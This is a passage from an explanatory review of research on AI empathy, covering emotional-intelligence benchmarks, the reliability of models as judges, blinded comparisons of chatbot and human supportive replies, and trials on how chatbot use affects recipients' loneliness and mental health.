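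Some of this independence only reflects a lack of variation. Ten of the 11 models had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141 when they predicted the participants' exact mood words, and a score that varies so little is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Lack of variation doesn't explain the mismatch between ranking replies and answering the yes-or-no questions, because the models differed reliably on both. Across conversations, the correlation between the two tasks was −.10.

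The models were also worse at following the feelings of the five participants who had a mental health diagnosis. On a score that gives partial credit for a similar emotion, the models averaged 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others, and all 11 models scored lower for the diagnosed group. Five people are too few to generalise from, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire's 20 words don't describe some people's feelings well. When the researchers gave the models each participant's mood and personality profile, most models did no better overall.

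People found the task hard too. Three annotators tried to predict the participants' choices in seven of the conversations. The weakest got 50% of the pairs right, no better than guessing, and the strongest got 72%. The best model on each conversation averaged 66.5%. Seven conversations are too few to show whether people or models are better at this, but the annotators' scores make 64.6% look less poor.

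Collecting conversations like these takes a lot of work, so other researchers have a model play the user. In *EIBench* (2026), 15 models did well in scenes that called for support or building rapport, but struggled to maintain boundaries when the simulated user pressured them. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 3,400 simulated dialogues with 17 models. The best models were statistically indistinguishable on subjective ratings of their conversation, but differed by a factor of up to nine on an objective measure of how well they tracked what the user wanted.

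### Why the scores are so much lower

The six models that Schlegel and colleagues tested averaged 81% on emotional intelligence tests written for people. The nine newer models tested in FACET averaged between 40% and 57% on its English questions. DeepSeek's V3 scored 84% on the tests written for people, while its R1, released a few months later, scored 44% on FACET. Emotional understanding is unlikely to have halved in that time, so differences between the tests must explain most of the gap.

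Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice tests. A rough correction is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). Guessing would earn 27% on the human tests, so the correction lowers the score of 81% to (0.81 − 0.27) / 0.73 = 0.74. GPT-5 correctly labelled 60% of FACET's openly expressed emotions in English, and the correction barely changes that score because there are 62 labels to choose from. The correction closes about a third of the gap between 81% and 60%.

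The fineness of the labels probably accounts for more. FACET has separate labels for anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment, frustration and dissatisfaction, and a near-synonym gets no credit when an item has a single right answer. The message from the writer who got the job and keeps picking up the phone to tell Mum is an awkward case. FACET has no label for grief, but it has sadness, desolation, dejection and longing, and it classes longing as a positive emotion. So two people who understood the message perfectly could choose different labels.

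The questions are also deliberately hard. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 drafted most of FACET's items, and psychologists rewrote and selected them, keeping misleading details to make the emotions harder to recognise. Sabour and colleagues designed EmoBench so that models couldn't rely on the most obvious associations. Some of the human tests' questions may also have been in the models' training data.

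The answer keys can also be disputed. In one of FACET's dilemmas, you are the best man at a friend's wedding and saw the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party. The day before the ceremony, the bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything. According to the key, the right answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. A model that suggests she talk to the groom loses the mark, although plenty of sensible people would give the same advice.

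EmoBench's answer keys for such dilemmas come from four annotators, two of whom had written or revised the question. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85), but Sabour and colleagues had changed options that seemed equally good until one was clearly best. AttuneBench's key for a participant's preferences is that participant's own judgement, which is the right source, but nobody else can be expected to match it perfectly.

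FACET has no scores from people, so it can't show whether 38% on hidden emotions is above or below what most people would get. Its comparisons between models are more informative than its absolute scores, because all nine models were given the same labels and scored against the same answer key.

### When a model marks the replies

FACET's dialogue ratings and EQ-Bench 3's rankings both depend on a model to judge which reply is better. Using a model as a judge is cheap, but it is sound only if its ratings match those that qualified people would give. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 conversations in which a person offered support to someone who described a problem. In some, a chatbot played the one with the problem. Three experts, three models and a group of crowdworkers answered the same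 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or encouraged the other person to say more.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The median agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but the figures for the individual questions support 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

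The comparison slightly favours Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The 0.60 therefore shows that Gemini was close to the experts as a group, but not that it agreed with them better than they agreed with one another.

Gemini and the experts agreed closely when the wording of a reply was enough to answer the question. Their agreement was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate, and 0.74 on practical advice. It was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. This weakness matters because a dismissive reply can do harm. When a single question asked how much empathy a reply showed, agreement was 0.35. A model is therefore a better judge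 when it marks specific behaviours than when it gives an overall mark for empathy.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) supports the same conclusion with therapy transcripts. Agreement between a model and human raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 on four aspects of empathy, and was lowest on the two where the human raters agreed least with one another.

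To choose FACET's judge, the researchers compared seven models' verdicts with those of three psychologists on 75 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall kappa was 0.64, slightly below GPT-5's 0.67. They chose Gemini because its agreement with the psychologists was more even across the five criteria, and especially because its kappa for naturalness was 0.57, while the other six models scored 0.33 to 0.43. GPT-5's low rating for naturalness is therefore on the criterion where the judges are least dependable. Gemini was also a contestant, but it came seventh in English and third in Chinese, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

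Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked conversations for empathy against nine detailed criteria, and four other models gave each one a single overall mark without seeing the criteria. The two sets of marks correlated at .75 over 50 conversations. But models learn from much the same text, so they may share tastes that people don't.

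Experts may not share the tastes of the people who need support, either. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had received the replies. On six of the nine questions, crowdworkers came closer to the recipients than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may both have rated generously, so their scores could match without their agreeing about what good support is. Still, the experts' agreement with the recipients was barely better than chance. Training a judge to mark like an expert, as FACET's researchers did with their instructions, may bring it no closer to the judgement of the person who sent the message.

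In AttuneBench, Mistral Large scored the replies that the 11 models drafted. Its scores correlated only weakly (.25 at most) with every other measure, including those based on the participants' own preferences.

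## Are their replies more empathetic than people's?

Comparing models with one another doesn't show whether any of them writes better replies than a person. To study that, researchers needed examples of empathetic replies written by people, and they began collecting them before chatbots were good at empathy. In 2019 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 short conversations between pairs of online workers. One worker described a situation that matched one of 32 emotions, such as pride or loneliness, and the other replied without seeing the emotion's name. Raters found models more empathetic after training on these conversations, but still scored people's replies highest.

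In 2021 Siyang Liu and colleagues collected about 1,000 longer conversations in which a trained supporter helped someone with a problem. The supporters labelled each of their messages with a strategy, such as a question, a reassurance, a suggestion or a story about themselves. The guidelines for supporters came from a counselling theory that advises exploring the problem and comforting the person before proposing any action.

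In both projects, people set the standard for models. Since ChatGPT came out, most researchers have instead compared the two directly. They take one message from someone who is upset or worried, collect one reply from a person and one from a model, and ask raters who don't know which is which how empathetic each reply is. This measures perceived empathy, usually as judged by an onlooker.

### Doctors against ChatGPT

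The best-known comparison is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It used 195 randomly chosen questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check health professionals' credentials. A verified doctor had already replied to each question. In December 2022 the researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians read each question with both replies, in random order and without names, then chose the better reply and rated the "empathy or bedside manner" of each from 1 to 5.

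The clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. Its replies had an average empathy score of 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the doctors' replies. About 45% of the chatbot's replies scored 4 or more, while fewer than 5% of the doctors' did.

In one exchange, someone had splashed bleach in their eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry, explained at length how to rinse the eye and when to get help, and ended by saying that blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's scored 2.33, though both offered the same reassurance.

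The five clinicians who did the rating were also co-authors. They did not know who had written each reply, but they may often have guessed, because ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) repeated the comparison using 65 of the same questions and 1,454 US adults who had no stake in the result. Each adult read one reply and imagined having asked the question. They also rated the chatbot's replies higher, but by a smaller margin: 0.65 points in the direct replication and about 1 point in the main analysis, compared with 1.5 among the clinicians.

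### Crisis responders against GPT-4

Doctors on a forum are there mainly to give information, so comparing AI with them is a weak test of empathy. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, looked for a stronger comparison. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones, and had GPT-4 write five empathetic replies to each.

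For the first experiment, ten online workers wrote compassionate replies to all ten accounts, and the researchers kept the work of the five they ranked highest. The 54 raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the workers' replies 3.50. In the third experiment, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto helpline who were trained to support callers in a crisis. The 247 raters gave almost the same scores as in the first experiment, 4.08 for GPT-4 and 3.47 for the volunteers. Raters who did not know the source chose GPT-4's reply 74% of the time, and GPT-4 had a smaller lead among raters who saw who had written each reply.

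GPT-4's lead over the volunteers was larger for bad experiences (0.71 points) than for good ones (0.51). Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who responds to their good news, and may want to share it with someone close.

The experiments had hundreds of raters but very few writers, so other raters would probably agree, but the results are much weaker evidence of how other helpline volunteers would have done. The volunteers had also trained for telephone calls, where they could listen, pause and ask questions, but here they had to type one message to a stranger who would never answer. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the five online workers no less compassionate than the five volunteers, which suggests that the task made little use of the volunteers' training.

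### Pooling the studies

Two teams have combined the results of many such comparisons. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on emotional support of all kinds. Its companion meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies, covers 19 effect sizes. All 19 favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, which Ong also worked on.

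*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 health care studies that used questions from real patients, not invented accounts like Ovsyannikova and colleagues'. In 13 of the 15, raters found a chatbot significantly more empathetic than the professionals. Thirteen studies had figures that could be pooled, 12 that favoured AI and one that favoured doctors. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

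A standardised difference d can be turned into the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then:

P = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For Howcroft and colleagues' figure, P = Φ(0.62) = 0.73, and for Ong and colleagues' it is Φ(0.38) = 0.65. On these averages, a person's reply would still be rated more empathetic 27% and 35% of the time, respectively.

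The results behind the average of 0.87 varied widely. Howcroft and colleagues' I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 97%. In answering complaints, GPT-4 scored 2.08 standard deviations higher than patient relations officers. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.15 higher than neurologists and 0.99 lower than dermatologists. The average lead was 0.51 in four studies of GPT-3.5, with an interval that included zero, and 1.03 in nine studies of GPT-4, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

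The professionals were answering their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. In one, the dermatology study, GPT-3.5 was rated less empathetic than the professionals. In the other, GPT-4 beat the staff of an internal medicine practice by 0.48, well below the average difference across the studies. Two studies are too few to prove much, but these are the closest to ordinary care, and they give the least support to the idea that chatbots have a large advantage.

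All the pooled results come from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. None of the 15 studies included the patients who had asked the questions among the raters. Fourteen used unvalidated measures of empathy, mostly a single question.

Later models have produced similar results. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* evaluates GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again on health questions from Reddit. Assessors judged both models' replies better than those of doctors on the forum in nine of ten respects, including empathy. In more than 90% of ratings, they agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic. GPT-5 fell below 90% and did significantly worse than Gemini, which fits the complaints in FACET about GPT-5's manner.

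There are also exceptions outside the two syntheses. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared doctors' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. On questions about patient education, both had a median empathy score of 4, but the middle half of scores ran from 3 to 5 for the doctors and from 3 to 4 for the chatbot. When a message called for a medical decision, the panel rated about half of the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% of the doctors'.

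### Why people like the replies

Scores alone don't reveal what a model does that a person doesn't. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (April 2026), Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the contents of replies into ten "tactics":

- emotional expression ("I'm so sorry to hear that")
- empowerment ("You are going to get through this")
- validation ("You're not overreacting")
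- information
- paraphrasing what the person said
- reappraisal, or offering another way to see the situation
- self-disclosure ("I've had that happen to me before too")
- advice
- offers of assistance
- questions

In their first study, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and freelancers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. Separate raters scored the models' replies 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations more empathetic than the freelancers'. Human annotators then marked every phrase that used a tactic.

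On average, a model's reply contained about as many different tactics as a person's, between five and six, but the models' tactics varied less from reply to reply. At least 97% of each model's replies paraphrased the post, at least 90% validated the writer's feelings and at least 89% gave advice. None of the models' replies disclosed a personal experience, while 17% of the freelancers' replies did. Between 1% and 11% of the models' replies included a question, depending on the model.

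The order hardly varied either. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave the tactics letters and wrote the usual sequence as a pattern:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them, a plus sign means one or more times, and a question mark means once or not at all. A typical reply may open by expressing emotion (X), then paraphrases (P) and validates (V). It then alternates between passages that give advice (A) and information (I) and tie them to the person's situation, and passages that offer validation, emotion, empowerment (E) or reappraisal (R).

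The message about the new job and Mum might get this invented reply:

| Part of the reply | Tactic | Code |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression | X |
| You've had wonderful news, and the first person you want to tell isn't there to hear it. | Paraphrasing | P |
| It makes complete sense to feel joy and grief at once. | Validation | V |
| You could write her a letter, or ring someone who knew her well. | Advice | A |
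| Milestones often bring grief back, even years later. | Information | I |
| Missing her today doesn't make what you've done any smaller. | Reappraisal | R |
| You earned this, and you'll be great at it. | Empowerment | E |
| Be gentle with yourself tonight. | Advice | A |

The sequence XPVAIREA follows the pattern through the second [AIP]+ and ends there. Gueorguieva and colleagues count such a reply as a match because they accept shorter versions of the pattern that cover the whole reply.

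A friend might instead write, "Congratulations! My dad died in March and I still save things up to tell him. What's the job?" This reply contains an emotional expression, a self-disclosure and a question, and the pattern doesn't include the last two. The short reply "Congratulations. Of course she's the one you want to ring" doesn't fit either, because it validates but gives no advice.

In the first study, the pattern fitted 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama 3.1's and 90% of Qwen2.5's, but only 40% of the freelancers'. When it fitted a model's reply, it covered 85% to 92% of the content. To check whether it also fitted other replies, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new posts with newer versions of the three models, this time using a language model to label the tactics. The pattern fitted 69% of GPT-4o's replies, 83% of Llama 3.3's and 60% of Qwen3's. It fitted 6% of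 the human replies, which were the top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words on the same posts.

These Reddit users wrote very differently from the freelancers. About 68% of their comments included a self-disclosure, perhaps because people who answer strangers on a forum have often been through something similar. The models' replies barely changed between the two studies, except that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave advice in only about 55% of theirs.

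The sequence closely resembles the advice that Liu and colleagues gave their supporters in 2021, so we would expect readers to like it. But Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for the models' usual template, not the most effective one, so their results can't show that the order itself raises ratings. Ruben and colleagues provide better evidence about the content of replies. Their student coders, who did not know that any of the replies came from a chatbot, found more validation, reassurance, attentive listening and collaborative language in ChatGPT's replies than in the doctors'. Participants rated replies with more of these relationship-building features as more empathetic, whether a doctor or ChatGPT had written them. The groups of features the students coded explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the doctors' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's, so much of ChatGPT's appeal remains unexplained.

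Gueorguieva and colleagues also expect people to notice a fixed template after several conversations, and a one-off rating wouldn't show this. The template also leaves little room for finding out more, and the models seldom asked questions. The invented reply above is written as if Mum has died, whereas asking "What do you remember?" would have let the writer explain.

### Did the people get a fair chance?

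Ruben and colleagues warn against treating the doctors on r/AskDocs as typical of their profession. These doctors were answering strangers anonymously and without pay, with no continuing responsibility for the patient. The student coders rated how hurried each reply seemed on a three-point scale. The doctors averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11, the largest difference on any of the 13 features they coded.

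Someone deciding whether a clinic should let a model draft its messages needs to compare the model's drafts with what busy doctors write, even in a hurry. But testing whether models are better at expressing empathy requires a comparison with people who have the time and a reason to try. The freelancers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study meet that standard better, since their job was to write a supportive reply. The models' lead over them was about half the average in Howcroft and colleagues' review. The two figures come from different messages and raters, but they suggest that lack of time and motivation explains part of the gap.

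Fatigue probably explains little of AI's advantage, since GPT-4's replies were rated more empathetic in Ovsyannikova's experiments even though each human writer had only ten messages to answer. "AI doesn't get tired," she says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, and that may matter a great deal on a helpline at the end of a night shift.

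Length is a more serious problem, because readers may take it as a sign of care. ChatGPT's replies to the medical questions were four times as long as the doctors'. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at doctors' replies that were longer than the median, the clinicians' preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it was 62%. In one of Howcroft and colleagues' studies, ChatGPT's full-length replies were rated significantly higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies were not.

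But longer replies can't be the whole explanation. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the freelancers and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words each. Llama 3.1 averaged 147 and Qwen2.5 averaged 166, and raters still found both more empathetic than the freelancers.

### A crowd in one voice

Even if the comparisons between models and people were perfectly fair, their results would be open to interpretation. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues that raters' preference for AI-generated empathy reflects something like the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of an average of many independent judgements to be more accurate than most of the individual ones.

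In the classic example, from 1906, Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair, and their average was very close. Suppose the true weight is 1,200 pounds and three people guess 1,100, 1,180 and 1,350. Their errors are 100, 20 and 150 pounds, but their average, 1,210, is off by only 10 because the high and low guesses offset each other.

Thornton thinks something similar happens when a model learns from the writing of countless people. In APS Observer's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he says the process "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses". If three friends answered the message about the job, one might offer congratulations, another might get carried away describing his own mother's funeral, and the third might say to look on the bright side. If all three also said that it must hurt not to be able to tell her, a reply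 that kept what they shared and dropped the rest would be better than any of theirs. Thornton concludes that people are getting "a synthesis of human empathy" and should not think of it as superhuman.

He doesn't deny the ratings. The preprint of his article refers to the "apparent superiority" of AI-generated empathy, and the published version to its "apparent preferability". He also notes in the published version that third parties did the judging. Separately, he argues by analogy with placebos that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. This ethical argument does not depend on the crowd explanation being right.

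Some of Gueorguieva and colleagues' results fit his account well. The models' replies are more alike, as averaging should make them. The tactics the freelancers used most were also those the models used most, with rank correlations between .94 and .98.

Averaging explains self-disclosure less well. Most of the Reddit comments contain it, so an average of what people write to one another online should contain plenty of it too, but the models in the first study never used it. Something besides averaging must have removed it, most likely post-training, in which developers can discourage a model from claiming experiences it hasn't had. The analogy with Galton's fair is also loose. People there were all guessing one true weight, whereas a message like the one about Mum has many good replies, and the average of several good replies may be bland.

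If Thornton is right, a model's lead should shrink when its replies are compared with those of a group instead of an individual, such as a reply that several people wrote together or the best of twenty separate attempts. The experiments by Ayers, Ovsyannikova and Gueorguieva and their colleagues all compared models with single writers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' first experiment came closest to such a test by using the best five writers out of ten, and GPT-4 still beat them by 0.73 standard deviations. But choosing the best half of a small group is a much weaker filter than choosing the best reply to each message, so that result doesn't rule out his explanation.

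## Do the people who receive the replies feel understood, and does it help them?

Most of the raters in those comparisons were judging replies to other people's problems. The person with the problem may judge differently, and usually knows when a machine is answering. A reply can also comfort someone briefly without improving their life. Researchers have therefore begun to ask recipients how single replies made them feel, and to follow chatbot users over several weeks.

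### The same words from a machine

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with, then sent each of them a reply. Some replies came from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and others from people with no training in giving support. The researchers labelled replies from either source as written by AI or by a person, so some labels were false.

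Recipients felt more heard when Bing Chat had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as written by AI. The researchers' university, USC (2024), reports that the two effects were about the same size. This suggests that a Bing Chat reply labelled as AI would make recipients feel about as heard as a person's reply labelled as human. The label's effect was smaller among people who felt more positive about AI.

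Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how believing that a person wrote a reply affects the recipient. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies to people's emotional situations, but the researchers told some recipients that a person had written them. Recipients found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, response delays and models. Recipients who suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped the supposed human author rated the reply lower.

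The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. That makes sense if recipients take such words as a description of what the author feels. For example, a reply to the writer who got the job and wants to phone Mum might say, "You have good news and can't tell the person you most want to tell." That shows understanding and is accurate whoever wrote it, whereas "My heart aches for you" is true only if its author feels that pain.

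*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested how close 492 students in Germany felt to a stranger after the two took turns answering questions online. Either a real student or Google's PaLM 2 had written the stranger's answers beforehand. When the questions were personal and participants believed that their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI partner than to the real one (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). On small talk, the difference was not statistically significant. PaLM 2's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But PaLM 2 was answering as invented students, so everything it disclosed was fiction. The result also comes from only six AI characters and six real students.

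When Kleinert and colleagues labelled the partner as AI, participants wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, compared with 1.2 points when the partner was labelled as human.

A machine's supposed lack of feeling can help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 US adults who had experienced or imagined an incident such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies were more likely to exceed their expectations. A 20-year-old whose father had died, quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, opened up more to ChatGPT because "I didn't feel I was being a burden".

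These results conflict with those of Rubin and colleagues on how the AI label affects people's feelings. The kind of trouble people had may explain part of the difference, since someone embarrassed by a slight may mainly want not to be judged, while a bereaved person may want someone to grieve with them. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only minor upsets and measured the effects immediately. They also warn that people's expectations of AI may change as they use it more.

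### What people choose

Outside the laboratory, people decide whom to turn to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants that choice. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the studies that used new AI replies, GPT-4o wrote them.

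In the fourth study, participants wrote about six of their own experiences, three good and three bad, and chose who should answer each one. Several hours later they received replies to up to two of them. The table shows how often participants chose a human, how many chose AI most of the time, and how much higher they rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Human authors | Human chosen | Participants who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
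|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online adults | Research assistants | 57% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 58% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online adults | Online workers | 58% | 26% | 0.26 |

The preference for people was consistent but mild, with participants choosing a human 58% of the time. AI's lead in the ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It shrank to a fifth of its size when Wenger and colleagues replaced the research assistants' replies with the best of the human ones that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected.

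The ratings in these studies do not compare the sources fairly, because people rated a source only after choosing it. A participant who picked the AI card was probably well disposed to AI at that moment. The comparison in the fourth study also leaves out everyone who received only one kind of reply. This self-selection may be why Wenger and colleagues found an advantage for AI even with honest labels, while Yin and colleagues, who assigned the replies at random, found that labelling a reply as AI cancelled the advantage. GPT-4o may also write better replies than Bing Chat did.

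Some critics argue that empathy is valuable because it takes effort to give. Participants rated replies that seemed to have taken more effort as more empathetic, and the link was generally stronger for human replies. But they thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, perhaps because they were judging how much work the text would have taken a person.

All the human replies came from strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept a less empathetic reply from someone he knows well. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available, but Wenger and Cameron's experiments always offered both a person and an AI.

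### Loneliness after weeks of conversation

Brief conversations with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues studied chatbots designed for companionship. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to these chatbots relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came largely from feeling heard. Studies lasting a week also found that loneliness fell.

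Longer trials of general-purpose chatbots are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to conversations on personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

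Participants ended the month very slightly less lonely (a regression coefficient of −0.02, with loneliness rated from 1 to 4), but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot or the season caused these changes. But they assigned people to groups at random, so they can compare the groups. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

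People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. The link with dependence was the strongest (0.10). But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people in that study were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. The study was also observational, so something else could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

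The largest trial so far included a comparison group, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group asked to talk to an AI ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the other group, and ate dinner alone more often.

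Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study's 12,365 participants found the conversations pleasant. One of the researchers, Louis Fréget, told her that some conversations might prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone.

With a sample that large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, gives a target of 8,000 people finishing, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The direction of the result is therefore better established than its practical importance. Participants also kept their own count of the days they talked to an AI. The researchers never saw the conversations, so the trial can't show which kinds did harm.

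Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16). People who took the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

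Few of these users were looking for comfort, since 84% said they mostly used AI for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. This suggests that a chatbot can reduce contact between people even when its replies don't mention feelings, so the result is only indirect evidence about empathetic replies.

### More empathy, but no less loneliness

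The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

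Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. But they were more likely to respond with empathy when texting a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks the important difference may be the chance to give support as well as receive it. Her trial did not test this separately, so it remains a guess.

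The comparison also favoured the human partners in some ways. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Another student at the same university might also become a friend, a possibility that better replies from Sam could not offer.

The results might differ for people with fewer chances to meet others. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that chatbots could help isolated older adults, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. The review also describes a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed for wellness reported better well-being than those without the app. Because the comparison group had no app, the study can't separate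 the effect of the conversations from the effect of expecting to feel better.

### A chatbot built for therapy

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental health symptoms. They trained it on dialogues based on established psychotherapy methods, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to the chatbot, Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

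Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures compare users with themselves before treatment. People on waiting lists often improve too, so Therabot's own effect is probably smaller.

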